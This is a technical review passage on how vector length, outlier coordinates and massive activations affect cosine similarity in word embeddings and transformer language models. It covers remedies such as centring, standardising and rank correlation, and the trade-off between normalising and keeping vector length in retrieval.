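where Z(c) makes the probabilities add up to 1 and π(w) is a starting weight for each word. An ordinary softmax gives every word the same starting weight, so the vectors have to account for frequency. Skip-gram's negative sampling in effect sets π(w) to the word's own frequency, and the vectors only have to account for departures from it. Yokoi and colleagues call these the uniform and Zipfian priors, after Zipf's law, which describes how unevenly word frequencies are spread.

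In large English corpora, "the" makes up about 5.9 per cent of words and "isotropy" about 0.0000035 per cent, a ratio of 1.7 million. In a context where both words have their usual probability, a model with the uniform prior must give "the" a dot product 14.3 higher than that of "isotropy", because log(1,700,000) is 14.3. With the Zipfian prior, the two dot products are equal. In a physics text where "isotropy" is 1,000 times more likely than usual, its dot product is 6.9 higher than that of "the" with the Zipfian prior, but still 7.4 lower with the uniform prior.

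Large dot products usually require long vectors. Yokoi and colleagues cite a model of text that uses the uniform prior and in which context vectors point evenly in all directions. In that model, the squared length of a word's vector rises linearly with the logarithm of the word's frequency. With the Zipfian prior, informative words need long vectors, but "the" can have a short one because its probability hardly changes between contexts.

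The same reasoning leads to Zipfian whitening, which weights each word by its frequency when computing averages and covariances. The usual method, uniform whitening, counts every vocabulary entry once, so "the" has no more influence than "scintillation" and rare words dominate. Among the 500 most frequent words in GloVe, Zipfian whitening gave the rarer words longer vectors, whereas uniform whitening did not.

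Yokoi and colleagues also averaged word vectors into sentence vectors and compared their similarities with human ratings. The scores, on a scale where 100 is perfect agreement, were:

| | GloVe | word2vec |
|---|---|---|
| Original vectors | 46.2 | 57.0 |
| Uniform whitening | 52.2 | 56.0 |
| Zipfian whitening | 66.9 | 66.5 |

Longer vectors have more influence on an average, so lengthening the vectors of informative words should help. But whitening also changes the angles between word vectors, so these scores don't show how much of the gain comes from length.

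### Length in current language models

A language model has an input table, which holds a vector for each token it reads, and an output table, which it uses to score each possible next token. Some models use a single table for both, which is called weight tying. *Weight Tying Biases Token Embeddings Towards the Output Space* (Lopardo, Harish and colleagues, 2026) examined two versions of OLMo-1B, an open language model, after 20 billion tokens of training. One version had separate tables and the other had a shared table. In the separate output table and the shared table, vector length rose with token frequency up to about 10,000 occurrences in a sample of English text, then declined. The separate input table had hardly changed from its random starting values, and nearly all its vectors had lengths between 0.8 and 1.0.

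Fully trained models show a different pattern. *How Many Bytes Has a BPE Model Seen?* (Zhang, Tong and colleagues, 2026) measured the tables of four recent open models. The developers haven't published their training data, so the paper estimated token frequencies from 540 megabytes of public text and an assumed mix of languages and subjects. In the input table of Qwen3.8-27B, the median length rose from 0.78 for the rarest tokens to 1.11 for tokens with a frequency of about one in 5,600, then fell to 1.05 for the most common. Length in the output table had almost no correlation with frequency (0.03), even though the uniform prior should make common tokens long there. The softmax argument therefore doesn't predict length reliably in a large trained model, perhaps because such a model can also store frequency in the directions of its vectors.

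The turning point varies from model to model. Qwen3.5-9B has the same vocabulary as Qwen3.8-27B, but its input lengths peak at tokens with a frequency of about one in 180,000. MiniMax-M3.1-Flash showed no decline. Zhang and colleagues also tried to estimate frequency from length for a group of single-byte tokens. The typical estimate was within about 12 per cent of the corpus figure for MiniMax and too low by a factor of four for Qwen3.8-27B. For the other two models it was too low by a factor of 50 to 60, because these tokens lay beyond the peak.

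Some researchers nevertheless treat the link between length and frequency as a general rule. *Revisiting Anisotropy in Language Transformers* (2026) cites Oyama and colleagues, among others, for the claim that frequent tokens have shorter vectors. That is true of well-trained skip-gram vectors, but in the input tables of Qwen3.8-27B and MiniMax, more frequent tokens have longer vectors over most of the frequency range. *Revealing the Numeracy Gap* (2025) used short vectors as a sign of frequency when it tested whether a text-embedding model for finance handles common numbers better than rare ones. It found no clear advantage for common numbers, but that result is hard to interpret without an independent count of how often the numbers occurred.

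Length is a better guide to whether a token has had any training. Qwen3.8-27B's input table contains 243 spare rows that no text can select, and their median length is 0.23, compared with 0.93 for ordinary tokens. In all four models, 13 single-byte tokens also have far shorter vectors than the trained tokens. These tokens represent the 13 byte values that cannot occur in valid UTF-8, the standard encoding for text.

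*Rethinking Contextualization by Reinterpreting Attention Head Channels* (2026) raises an objection that concerns tokens with untouched rows like these. If rarity measures information, a token that never appeared in training carries an infinite amount, even though its vector is random and should have almost no effect on the model. The objection holds against measures based on frequency alone, but not against information gain, which depends on a word's neighbours and is therefore undefined for a word that has none. The measured vectors of such tokens are also short.

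### Length in networks trained only on cosine

Some networks develop informative lengths even though their training objective ignores length. Draganov, Vadgama and colleagues (2025), in *On the Importance of Embedding Norms in Self-Supervised Learning*, studied image networks trained to give two altered copies of the same picture a high cosine. Because cosine ignores length, the gradient is always at a right angle to the vector, so by Pythagoras's theorem each step makes the vector longer. A step of 0.1 from a vector of length 1 gives a length of √1.01, or about 1.005.

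The vectors of images that resemble many others should receive more updates in the same direction and so grow longer. In a simulation with classes of unequal size, the vectors of the common classes did grow longer. Real networks are less predictable because all their vectors depend on the same weights, and in one type of network the vectors shrank during training. Draganov and colleagues leave open how closely theory can link the length of an image's vector to the image's distance from the training data.

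Draganov and colleagues trained networks on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. Vectors were slightly shorter for new photographs from the same collection than for the training photographs, and much shorter for photographs from CIFAR-100, which has different classes. The pattern was the same when they trained on CIFAR-100 and tested on CIFAR-10. Images with longer vectors were also easier to classify, and people who labelled them agreed more often. The researchers interpret length as the network's confidence, though the results fit familiarity equally well.

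Length also affects training, even though the objective does not depend on it. The gradient shrinks as the vector grows, and the most that one step can improve the cosine is inversely proportional to the square of the length, so doubling the length cuts this maximum to a quarter. For one network trained on an uneven version of CIFAR-10, starting with smaller weights raised accuracy from 47.0 to 61.7 per cent.

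### What normalising discards

The information lost by normalising depends on the model. In a well-trained skip-gram model, length mostly measures how informative a word is, mixed with sampling error for rare words. In the input table of a current language model, length is a rough and sometimes misleading sign of frequency. In a network trained on cosine, normalising leaves the learned similarities unchanged, but the user can no longer use length to tell familiar inputs from unfamiliar ones. A token that never appeared in training has a random direction, and normalising makes its vector as long as any other.

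Normalising removes the advantage that long vectors have in a dot product, whatever made them long, but it doesn't remove every effect of frequency. Wilson and Schakel found that a vector's direction shifts with the word's frequency even when its contexts stay the same, and they cite earlier work in which a classifier could identify very rare words from the direction of their vectors alone. Word frequency can therefore still distort cosine similarity.

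When a program averages word vectors into a sentence vector, normalising before averaging can give a different result from normalising afterwards. Take u = (0.9, 0.1), the short vector about light, and v = (2, 4), the long one that is mostly about food. Their average is (1.45, 2.05), which leans towards food. If we normalise them first, the average is (0.72, 0.50), which leans towards light. Normalising only the finished average keeps the extra weight of the longer vector. If length may be useful later, a program can store it as an extra number beside the normalised vector.

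## Measurements of transformers: a few large coordinates dominate similarity

In many transformers, a few native coordinates are so much larger than the others that they largely determine a vector's direction as well as its length. Normalising the vector doesn't change this, because it preserves the proportions between coordinates. Cosine similarity therefore depends almost entirely on those few coordinates.

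In the language model RoBERTa, the average cosine similarity between random words is above 0.5 in nearly every layer. *Positional Artefacts Propagate Through Masked Language Model Embeddings* (2020) suggested that the cause was a handful of outlier coordinates, which also carried information about a token's position in the text. Training the same model from a different random start produced outliers in different coordinates, so a coordinate's number has no significance.

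### Splitting cosine by coordinate

Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, measured how much each coordinate contributes. For two vectors u and v, the contribution of coordinate i is

uᵢvᵢ / (|u| |v|)

They averaged each coordinate's contribution to the cosine over 500,000 random pairs of tokens from Wikipedia, for four transformers with 768 coordinates each. For each transformer, the averages for all the coordinates add up to the expected cosine of two random tokens.

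| Vectors | Expected cosine | Share from the largest contributor |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, layer 12 | 0.885 | 76% |
| BERT, layer 11 | 0.506 | 88% |
| RoBERTa, layer 12 | 0.745 | 66% |
| XLNet, layer 11 | 0.981 | 99.6% |
| word2vec | 0.130 | 3% |
| GloVe | 0.104 | 11% |

A single coordinate also accounted for 99 per cent of the expected cosine similarity in layer 10 of XLNet. In that model's final layer, the largest coordinate averaged 180, while the others averaged about −0.08 with a standard deviation of 0.77.

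A coordinate could raise the average cosine by adding roughly the same amount to every pair, which would leave the ranking of pairs largely unchanged. To test this, Timkey and van Schijndel deleted the coordinate that contributed most, recalculated the cosines and checked how well the new values predicted the old ones. For word2vec, r² was 0.998, so the deletion hardly mattered. For layer 11 of BERT, it was 0.046, so the other 767 coordinates accounted for less than 5 per cent of the variation in cosine. In GPT-2's final layer, r² was still 0.819 after one deletion but fell to 0.232 after three.

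### How one coordinate takes over

Suppose each token's vector has 768 coordinates. One is always 100, and the others vary independently around zero with a variance of 1. A typical squared length is 10,000 + 767 = 10,767. The dot product of two unrelated tokens' vectors is about 10,000, because the products of the other coordinates mostly cancel. Their cosine is therefore about 10,000 / 10,767 = 0.93.

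Normalising turns the 100 into 0.96 and shrinks the other coordinates in proportion, so the cosine is still 0.93. Centring subtracts the 100 from every vector, so unrelated tokens then have cosines close to 0, with a standard deviation of about 0.04.

Even a constant coordinate can change the ranking. Suppose its value is 100 for every token. If two unrelated tokens have other coordinates of length 20, with a cosine of 0 between them, their full cosine is 10,000 / 10,400 = 0.96. If two related tokens have other coordinates of length 40, with a cosine of 0.5, their full cosine is 10,800 / 11,600 = 0.93, so the unrelated pair ranks higher. The shorter a token's remaining part is, the closer the whole vector lies to the outlier's axis. Differences in length therefore become differences in angle, which normalising cannot remove.

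### The same pattern in later models

Holmström, Bollmann and Kuhlmann examined 21 language models with 125 million to 14 billion parameters in *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures* (2026). "Anisotropy" means that vectors crowd into a narrow range of directions. In the layers where languages shared their representations most, the average cosine between random vectors ranged from 0.86 to 0.99.

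Very different sets of vectors can have a similar average cosine. The average was 0.99 for both OPT-6.7B and Qwen3-8B, but describing 98 per cent of the variance took 3,477 principal components in OPT and two in Qwen. OPT's vectors have a large shared offset and vary around it in thousands of directions, whereas Qwen's vary almost entirely within a plane. Holmström and colleagues trained classifiers to recognise which of ten languages a vector came from. In the affected layers of Qwen, a classifier that used only the components with the most variance did no better than chance, while one that used the remaining components was right 96 to 99 per cent of the time.

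Principal components can mix coordinates, so those results do not show that individual coordinates are responsible. Parupudi (2026), in *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings*, measured individual coordinates in 19 models that turn sentences into vectors. In nine of them, the coordinate with the most variance held more than 1 per cent of the total. GPT-2 had the highest share, at 41 per cent. Eight of the nine were plain language models, including Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B, and the other was E5-Mistral, a model trained to produce text embeddings. Most models trained for comparing texts had no coordinate above 1 per cent. Outside text, *Assessing the Impact of Anisotropy in Neural Representations of Speech* (2025) found outlier coordinates in a speech model, most prominently in layers 22 and 23.

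Some measurements of recent models show little crowding. *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations* (2026) compared the last-token vectors of different prompts and found an average cosine of about 0.2 in a Llama and a Mistral model, compared with 0.8 in a Pythia model. The choice of last tokens may explain the low figures, because the most extreme values in Llama models occur on only a few tokens, especially the first.

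Crowding can also make comparisons between models unreliable. *Shared Emotion Geometry Across Small Language Models* (2026) calculated the cosines between emotion vectors within each of 12 models, then correlated the results between models. The base version of Gemma-3 1B had correlations of only 0.17 to 0.25 with the other eleven. The paper attributes this to noise dominating the cosine measurement, and warns against concluding that Gemma represents emotions unusually.

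### Useless for similarity, useful for prediction

Coordinates that dominate cosine similarity do not necessarily have a large effect on the model's predictions. Timkey and van Schijndel set one coordinate at a time to zero and used KL divergence to measure how much the predicted probabilities changed. Outlier coordinates often had more effect than ordinary ones, but far less than their share of cosine would suggest. In XLNet and GPT-2, zeroing the coordinates that dominated cosine changed the predictions very little.

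Later work on larger models qualifies that result. In *Not a nuisance but a useful heuristic*, Macocco, Graichen and colleagues (2025) studied the last layer of eight language models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. They defined an outlier coordinate as one whose typical value is among the most extreme 1 per cent of all values in the layer, and found between 4 and 38 in each model. When they set all of a model's outliers to zero at once, the share of next tokens predicted correctly fell from 49.9 to 32.2 per cent in a Qwen model and from 43.0 to 34.3 per cent in Pythia-12B. Zeroing the same number of random coordinates never changed the share by more than 0.1 percentage points. But in OPT-13B and a Gemma model, zeroing the outliers also had little effect.

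In most of the models, these coordinates bias predictions towards common words. When Macocco and colleagues kept only the 36 outlier coordinates in Pythia-12B, the model predicted 195 different tokens across 50,000 texts, compared with 7,504 normally. It predicted "the" more than 15,000 times.

A coordinate that is always large is a convenient place to store word frequency. In an ordinary softmax model, the dot product for "the" has to be 14.3 higher than the one for "isotropy" in an average context. If one coordinate of every context vector is 100, the output vector for "the" only has to be 0.143 higher on that axis. Neither output vector has to be long, which may help explain why vector length in Qwen3.8-27B's output table has almost no correlation with word frequency. Raising the score for "the" this way improves predictions, but the increase is the same in every context, so it doesn't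 help measure how similar two contexts are.

### Massive activations

The outliers that Macocco and colleagues studied are large on most tokens. Massive activations are more extreme but occur on only a few tokens, usually the first token of a text or a delimiter such as a full stop or line break. They can be around a thousand times larger than ordinary values and appear mainly in the middle layers.

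Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, traced extreme values through several Llama and Qwen models. Each transformer layer has an attention block followed by a feed-forward block, which processes each token separately. One or two early feed-forward blocks add the extreme values to the residual stream. Since later blocks only add to this stream, the values persist until one or more blocks near the end cancel them by adding values of the opposite sign.

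Studies from 2026 find that the jump happens early and abruptly, though not always in a single layer. Sun and colleagues place it in the second layer of Llama 2 7B, and so do Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models*. Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Single Layer to Explain Them All*, trace it to layer 7 of Qwen3-4B and argue that one such layer exists in every model family they studied. But in Qwen2.5-7B, Sun and colleagues found that the fourth and fifth layers both contribute.

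#### How a feed-forward block produces them

The feed-forward block in these models computes two linear functions of its input, passes one through a gate and multiplies the results. If both functions respond strongly to the same feature of the input, the output grows with the square of that feature.

Sun and colleagues describe the feature as a direction s. For the coordinates that become extreme, the output is approximately

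λ (s · h)² = λ d cos²θ

where h is the normalised input, d is the number of coordinates, θ is the angle between s and h, and λ is a large number that depends on the output coordinate. A random input in 4,096 dimensions has an average cos²θ of 1/4,096, so the output is about λ. An input that points exactly along s gives 4,096λ. The extreme coordinates share nearly the same s, which explains why they become large together and in fixed proportions.

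This formula assumes that the gate passes its input through unchanged. Mao and colleagues tested that assumption by comparing the vectors before and after the gate. If the gate did nothing, the cosine between them and the ratio of their lengths would both be 1. In Llama 2 7B the cosine was 0.97 and the length ratio was 0.81, but in Qwen2.5-1.5B they were 0.23 and 0.16. Mao and colleagues judged the assumption roughly valid in only one of six models.

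Their own explanation centres on a single coordinate of the block's input. In Llama-3.2-1B it is coordinate 894, which was 8.8 for the first token in one example, while every other coordinate was below 2 in absolute value. When they fed random numbers into the block, the output contained massive activations if the largest number was in coordinate 894, but not if it was in coordinate 0 or 1742. The triggering coordinate was different in each of the six models, and in three of them it had to be strongly negative instead of positive.

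The two explanations are closer than they seem. The gate leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and reduces large negative ones to nearly zero. The vector after the gate can therefore differ greatly from the vector before it, even though the few units that produce the extreme values pass through almost unchanged. Mao and colleagues also derive an output that grows with the square of the trigger. The two explanations still differ on whether the trigger is a single native coordinate or a direction that may combine many.

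Shi and colleagues add that the normalisation just before the feed-forward block helps trigger the jump. In layer 7 of Qwen3-4B, its learned gains enlarge the first token much more than other tokens. Each gain scales a single coordinate, so this is consistent with a trigger concentrated in one or a few coordinates.

#### Why the first token?

A token in these models can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so the first token attends only to itself. Attention therefore applies the same linear map to the first token's vector whatever text follows, and Sun and colleagues find that this map turns the vector towards the trigger direction. They placed every vocabulary item of seven models in first position, and between 98.4 and 99.9 per cent of the items developed massive activations. Delimiters reach a similar state because they attend mostly to themselves in the early layers.

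GPT-2 works differently. It adds a learned vector for each position to the token's own vector. *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* (Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel, 2026) found that the first feed-forward block turns the vector for position 1 into massive activations. These activations help make the first token an attention sink, a token that receives a large share of attention whatever it means. Replacing the vector for position 1 with the one for position 2 cut attention to the first token to 3 per cent of its usual level, whereas blanking out the word itself made almost no difference. Llama models don't add position vectors in this way but still have attention sinks, so Ran-Milo and colleagues conclude that no single mechanism explains the sinks in all architectures.

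### How normalisation makes these tokens look alike

Before each block, a model normalises every token's vector, often by dividing it by its root mean square (RMSNorm). GPT-2 and BERT use LayerNorm, which subtracts the average of the token's coordinates and then divides by their standard deviation. This differs from standardising, which uses the average and standard deviation of each coordinate across many tokens. An outlier coordinate remains an outlier after either LayerNorm or RMSNorm. In the earlier example with one coordinate at 100, the average over all 768 coordinates is about 0.13, so subtracting it leaves the outlier at 99.87.

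Suppose a token has 4,096 coordinates, one at 1,000 and the rest at 1 or −1. Its root mean square is

√((1,000² + 4,095) / 4,096) = 15.7

RMSNorm therefore turns the 1,000 into about 64 and the others into about 0.06. Before any learned gains are applied, no coordinate of its output can exceed √4,096 = 64, so this one is very close to the limit.

If another token also has 1,000 on that axis but unrelated values elsewhere, the cosine between the two vectors is 0.996. The next block receives almost the same vector for both tokens, although they may represent different words. Sun and colleagues observed this in Llama 2 7B, where the vectors of such tokens varied before the jump and were nearly identical after it. Shi and colleagues found that the first token's direction in Qwen3-4B also stayed nearly the same across texts and through the middle layers.

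These tokens are equally sparse before and after RMSNorm, although Sun and colleagues describe normalisation as making them sparse. The sum of the vector's absolute values divided by its length is 5.1 in both cases, out of a maximum of 64. The block that added the 1,000 created the sparsity, and RMSNorm made the remaining coordinates too small to noticeably affect the next block.

Almost any word has a large value on this axis when it comes first in the input, so this kind of sparsity doesn't mean that the axis represents a concept. Someone who sorted tokens by their value on the axis would find opening words and punctuation at the top, and might mistake an effect of the model's internal processing for a feature of language.

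The model doesn't need such large values either. Sun and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter models with different normalisation schemes. Adding a second RMSNorm at the end of each block cut the largest value from 3,818 to 520. The attention sinks remained, and the model predicted text slightly better.

#### Effects on averages and variances

Massive activations can also affect measurements of other tokens. Many programs represent a sentence by the average of its token vectors. If the first token has 1,000 on one axis and the other tokens are close to zero there, the average is 50 for a sentence of 20 tokens and 25 for one of 40. The largest coordinate of the sentence vector then depends mostly on the sentence's length. If each token's other 4,095 coordinates vary independently around zero with a variance of 1, two unrelated sentences of 20 tokens have a cosine of about 0.92.

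A few large coordinates can also dominate the variance. If one token in 100 has a value of 1,000 on an axis and every other value has a variance of 1, that axis accounts for 71 per cent of the variance across all 4,096 coordinates. This may partly explain why two components were enough to describe Qwen3-8B. For the same reason, some tests of whether vectors line up with native coordinates leave these tokens out.

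### Remedies

Rescaling similarity scores can easily hide a high baseline. In *Investigating Idiomaticity in Word Representations*, He, Garcia and colleagues (2024) propose a scaled similarity that uses the similarity of unrelated items as the new lower bound. This makes small differences easier to read, but they acknowledge that it doesn't directly address outlier coordinates. If the same lower bound applies to every pair, the ranking of the pairs stays the same.

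Other methods change the vectors. To compare them, suppose again that 767 coordinates each have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, but the outlier now varies, with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 30. The last column gives the outlier's share of the total squared length, summed over all the vectors.

| Method | Average similarity of unrelated tokens | Outlier's share |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.90 | 93% |
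| Normalising | 0.90 | about 90% |
| Centring | 0 | 54% |
| Standardising | 0 | 0.13% |
| Centring and removing the top component | 0 | 0% |
| Replacing values with ranks | 0.004 | 0.4% |

Centring brings each coordinate's average to zero but leaves an outlier that outweighs the other 767 coordinates combined. Standardising gives the outlier the same weight as any other coordinate. Removing the top principal component deletes the outlier and any useful information it contained.

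The last method ranks the coordinates within each vector from smallest to largest and correlates the ranks. *Correlation Coefficients and Semantic Textual Similarity* (2019) recommends rank correlation when the values in a vector are far from a bell curve, because ranking limits the effect of outliers. The largest coordinate gets the same rank whether its value is 5 or 5,000.

Timkey and van Schijndel compared these methods by checking how well the resulting similarities agreed with human ratings of word pairs:

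- Standardising was the most successful and improved agreement in almost every layer, except the early layers of BERT.
- Centring alone helped in most models, but not in the final layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, where the outliers vary too much.
- Removing the top seven components usually helped, but did little for the final layers of RoBERTa and GPT-2. In RoBERTa, removing only one worked better.
- Rank correlation helped in every layer of every model, though often less than standardising or removing components.

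Before these corrections, the final layers seemed much worse than the middle ones at representing word meaning, because a few coordinates hid information those layers already contained. With the corrections, the final layers did about as well as the middle ones or better.

Parupudi's sentence tests give stronger support for removing components. In the nine models with a dominant coordinate, cosine similarity had an average rank correlation of 0.324 with the correct answers. Comparing the vectors by rank correlation instead of cosine raised this score by 0.053. Keeping cosine but removing the top ten components raised it further, to 0.417, and eliminated 87 per cent of the best alternative measure's advantage over cosine. Removing ten random directions eliminated only 10 per cent, so the improvement did not come just from having fewer dimensions. Normalising the vectors first changed the average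 advantage of the alternatives by less than 0.001.

In the ten models without a dominant coordinate, removing the top ten components lowered cosine's score by 0.014, because those components carried useful information. The alternative measures gained only 0.001 on average in these models, so plain cosine was the sensible choice.

Rank correlation needs only the two vectors, while the other methods need statistics from a representative collection. Massive activations can distort those statistics. If one token in 100 has a value of 1,000 on an axis, the standard deviation there is about 100, so standardising divides the ordinary values on that axis by about 100. It is better to exclude such tokens before computing the statistics.

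Standardising and ranking depend on the native coordinates, so rotating the vectors first would change their results, whereas centring and removing principal components would give the same cosines after any rotation. When an outlier lies along one native coordinate, standardising can reduce its weight without changing the relative sizes of the other coordinates. A random rotation would spread the same outlier across all 768 coordinates, and dividing each by its own standard deviation would no longer reduce the outlier's weight selectively.

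## Tests on human judgements and tasks: when discarding length helps

Algebra can show how length affects a similarity score, but judging whether the score is any good requires comparing it with an outside standard, such as people's judgements of meaning or lists of the documents that answer a question.

### Frequent words and human judgements

*Problems with Cosine as a Measure of Embedding Similarity* (Zhou, Ethayarajh and colleagues, 2022) tested BERT's vectors on the Word-in-Context (WiC) dataset. Each of its 5,428 examples has two sentences that share a word, and an expert label for whether the word means the same thing in both. For example, "carry" has different meanings in "people carry camping gear" and "sound carries over water". The researchers counted the meanings as the same if the cosine between the word's two vectors was above 0.8, the threshold that worked best on the training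 examples. This agreed with the experts 66 per cent of the time. In the tenth of examples with the most frequent words, the experts labelled 54 per cent as having the same meaning, but only 25 per cent had a cosine above the threshold.

Frequent words tend to have more senses, which could explain their lower cosines. But the effect of frequency remained when Zhou and colleagues controlled for the number of senses, and it appeared even among examples that the experts had given the same label. It also appeared in a second dataset, where people rated the similarity of words in context from 1 to 10.

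The likely cause is that a frequent word's vectors are more spread out. For each of 39,621 words, Zhou and colleagues took the vectors of ten occurrences and measured the smallest ball containing them. The ball's radius correlated with the logarithm of word frequency at 0.62. They also give a geometric argument that links larger balls to lower cosines, but it holds only in two dimensions and doesn't cover comparisons of a word with itself.

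Wannasuphoprasit, Zhou and Bollegala (2023), in *Solving Cosine Similarity Underestimation between High Frequency Words by ℓ2 Norm Discounting*, attribute the low cosines between frequent words to vector length instead. They found that frequent words have longer average vectors in BERT, and reasoned that cosine is too low because it divides by those lengths. But changing a vector's length doesn't change its cosines, so the lower cosines must come from wider angles.

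Their correction divides the cosine by a factor for each word:

score(x, y) = cos(x, y) / (α(x) α(y)), with α = 1 + m(b − log f)

Here f is the word's frequency, and m and b are fitted numbers, with a separate pair for function words such as "the". For other words, m is 0.00427 and b is 4.821. If the logarithm is natural, a word that occurs a million times has an α of 0.96, which raises the cosine between two of its occurrences by 8 per cent. A word that occurs 100 times is almost unaffected. Despite the method's name, α corrects for word frequency and does not depend on vector length.

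The bias against frequent words is real, but correcting for frequency has done little to improve agreement with people. Wannasuphoprasit and colleagues fitted the four numbers and a new threshold on WiC's training examples. On separate examples, the share of same-meaning pairs that the method found rose from 75 to 84 per cent, but the share of pairs it correctly labelled as same-meaning, out of all those it gave that label, fell from 64 to 61 per cent. WiC is split about evenly between the two labels, so these figures imply that overall accuracy fell from about 66 to 65 per cent. The test covered one version of BERT and one dataset. Zhou and colleagues had already added frequency to a linear model that predicts human ratings from cosine, which raised the variation explained only from 44.3 to 44.6 per cent.

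### Normalising one side only

A search engine compares a query vector with a document vector. Cosine normalises both, and the dot product normalises neither. *When Does Embedding Magnitude Matter?* (Feng and Watanabe, 2026) also tested normalising only the query or only the document.

Suppose a query vector has length 3. Document A has length 1 and a cosine of 0.8 with the query, and document B has length 2 and a cosine of 0.5.

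| What to normalise | Score | Document A | Document B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both (cosine) | cos θ | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Document only | Q cos θ | 2.4 | 1.5 |
| Query only | D cos θ | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| Neither (dot product) | Q D cos θ | 2.4 | 3.0 |

The query's length multiplies every document's score by the same number, so it can't change the ranking; only the document's length can put B ahead of A. The first two methods therefore always rank documents in the same order as each other, and so do the last two.

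Query length does matter in training. The training objective multiplies each score by a fixed loss scale, here 20, and turns the results into probabilities that should favour the right document. Suppose the right document has a cosine of 0.8 and a wrong one 0.7, and only documents are normalised. The right document gets a probability of 73 per cent if the query has length 0.5, 88 per cent at length 1 and 98 per cent at length 2. If the cosines are swapped, the strength of the correction to the right document is 7, 18 and 39 at those lengths. Mistakes on long queries therefore change the model more, and the model can learn which queries should be long.

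Normalising only the documents during training can improve the directions of the vectors. When Feng and Watanabe ranked documents by cosine, models trained this way scored 1.6 to 3.3 points higher than models trained on cosine.

### Results in document search

Feng and Watanabe trained three models on web search questions. Contriever and RetroMAE had already been prepared for search, while Qwen3-0.6B was a general-purpose language model. The tests included BEIR, which has 14 varied search collections, and BRIGHT, which has 12 collections where finding the right document takes reasoning. Scores run from 0 to 100 and are higher when relevant documents appear near the top of the first ten results.

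| Model and training examples | Test | Both normalised | Document only | Query only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contriever, 82,000 | BEIR | 41.0 | 42.5 | 44.0 | 43.5 |
| Contriever, 82,000 | BRIGHT | 7.4 | 9.8 | 12.7 | 12.5 |
| RetroMAE, 82,000 | BEIR | 38.3 | 41.2 | 41.1 | 40.1 |
| RetroMAE, 82,000 | BRIGHT | 6.1 | 9.5 | 9.4 | 8.7 |
| Qwen3-0.6B, 82,000 | BEIR | 42.6 | 42.7 | 29.7 | 15.4 |
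| Qwen3-0.6B, 82,000 | BRIGHT | 10.4 | 9.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Qwen3-0.6B, 503,000 | BEIR | 44.8 | 45.3 | 21.1 | 13.4 |
| Qwen3-0.6B, 503,000 | BRIGHT | 11.1 | 13.5 | 0.2 | 0.1 |

Keeping the length of document vectors raised Contriever's score on BRIGHT from 7.4 to 12.7. In the model trained this way, vectors for relevant documents in BRIGHT were on average 1.22 standard deviations longer than those for irrelevant ones. In BEIR there was no average difference in length, yet the score still rose by 3 points, so some of the benefit may come from training. On questions like those in the training data, the gain was only half a point.

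Across collections, the difference in length between relevant and irrelevant documents correlated with Contriever's gain at 0.57. Feng and Watanabe suggest measuring this difference to estimate the benefit without training a new model. But they calculated the correlation using lengths from models already trained with document length kept. In the cosine-trained Contriever, the difference on BRIGHT was much smaller, at 0.36 standard deviations.

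Keeping the length of document vectors lowered Qwen's BEIR score from 42.6 to 29.7 when it was trained on 82,000 examples. Feng and Watanabe suggest that a general language model needs more data to learn how length relates to relevance. Six times as much data helped when only the documents were normalised, but when only the query was normalised, the score fell further, to 21.1. They ran each Qwen experiment only once.

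A fourth model, E5, had a built-in normalising step. When Feng and Watanabe removed it and trained with the dot product, E5 scored 94 on a small validation set if they ranked by dot product, but 23 if they ranked the same vectors by cosine. The high score must depend on both length and angle, because ranking by length alone would give every query the same results, and the roughly 10,000 passages in that set answer many different questions. Feng and Watanabe's conclusion that the model relied solely on length therefore can't be right.

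### How much of the gain comes from tuning

Cosine can't exceed 1, so a cosine-trained model depends heavily on the loss scale to separate right answers from wrong ones. A model that keeps length can partly make up for a low scale by producing longer vectors. Feng and Watanabe chose a scale of 20 for the main search experiments because cosine peaked there. This was true of questions like the training data, but not of the other tests. Here are Contriever's scores in a single run at two scales:

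| Test | Cosine, scale 20 | Cosine, scale 40 | Query only, scale 20 | Query only, scale 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BEIR | 40.4 | 42.8 | 44.1 | 43.7 |
| BRIGHT | 7.1 | 9.5 | 13.0 | 12.5 |
| Questions that need several documents | 50.4 | 57.9 | 57.2 | 58.3 |

Doubling the scale cuts the gap on BRIGHT from 5.9 points to 3.0 and nearly closes the other two gaps. The document vector's length still helps on BRIGHT, but much of its apparent advantage elsewhere came from a scale setting that worked poorly for cosine.

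The same problem affects their film recommendation experiments. On the larger of two datasets, with a loss scale of 30, cosine scored 4.61 and the dot product 5.35. With a scale of 10, cosine scored 5.46, and the best result for any method at any scale was 5.50. On the smaller dataset, cosine's best score was 9.10 and the best overall was 9.21. On both datasets, the gap between cosine and the best result is within the variation between runs, so neither measure is clearly better after tuning. This comparison concerns user–film scores, whereas the rescaling problem that Steck and colleagues described affects cosines between films.

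### Tasks with interchangeable sides

Feng and Watanabe propose, as a general rule, using cosine when a task treats its two sides as interchangeable and otherwise keeping the length of at least one side. When judging whether two sentences mean the same thing, the sentences are interchangeable because the answer shouldn't depend on which comes first. Normalising only one side makes the score depend on the order. If the sentence vectors have lengths 1 and 2 and a cosine of 0.5, the score is 1.0 in one order and 0.5 in the other.

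On a standard test of sentence similarity, Contriever's scores correlated with human ratings at 0.788 using cosine and 0.784 using the dot product. Normalising only the first sentence's vector lowered the correlation to 0.413, and normalising only the second's lowered it to 0.371. For RetroMAE, the dot product was ahead of cosine by 0.001. The large drops come from treating the two sentences differently, and normalising both has almost no advantage over normalising neither on this test.

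The rule correctly predicted whether cosine would win in all six kinds of task Feng and Watanabe studied, but it is sometimes unclear which tasks count as interchangeable. In knowledge graph completion, a program fills in missing facts, such as the capital of a country. Feng and Watanabe classify this task as interchangeable because the standard score averages over predicting the capital from the country and the country from the capital. Cosine won 14 of 16 comparisons, and Euclidean distance won the other two. But the task also looks like search, with a question on one side and candidate answers on the other, so someone who classified it by its structure could have predicted that cosine would not win.

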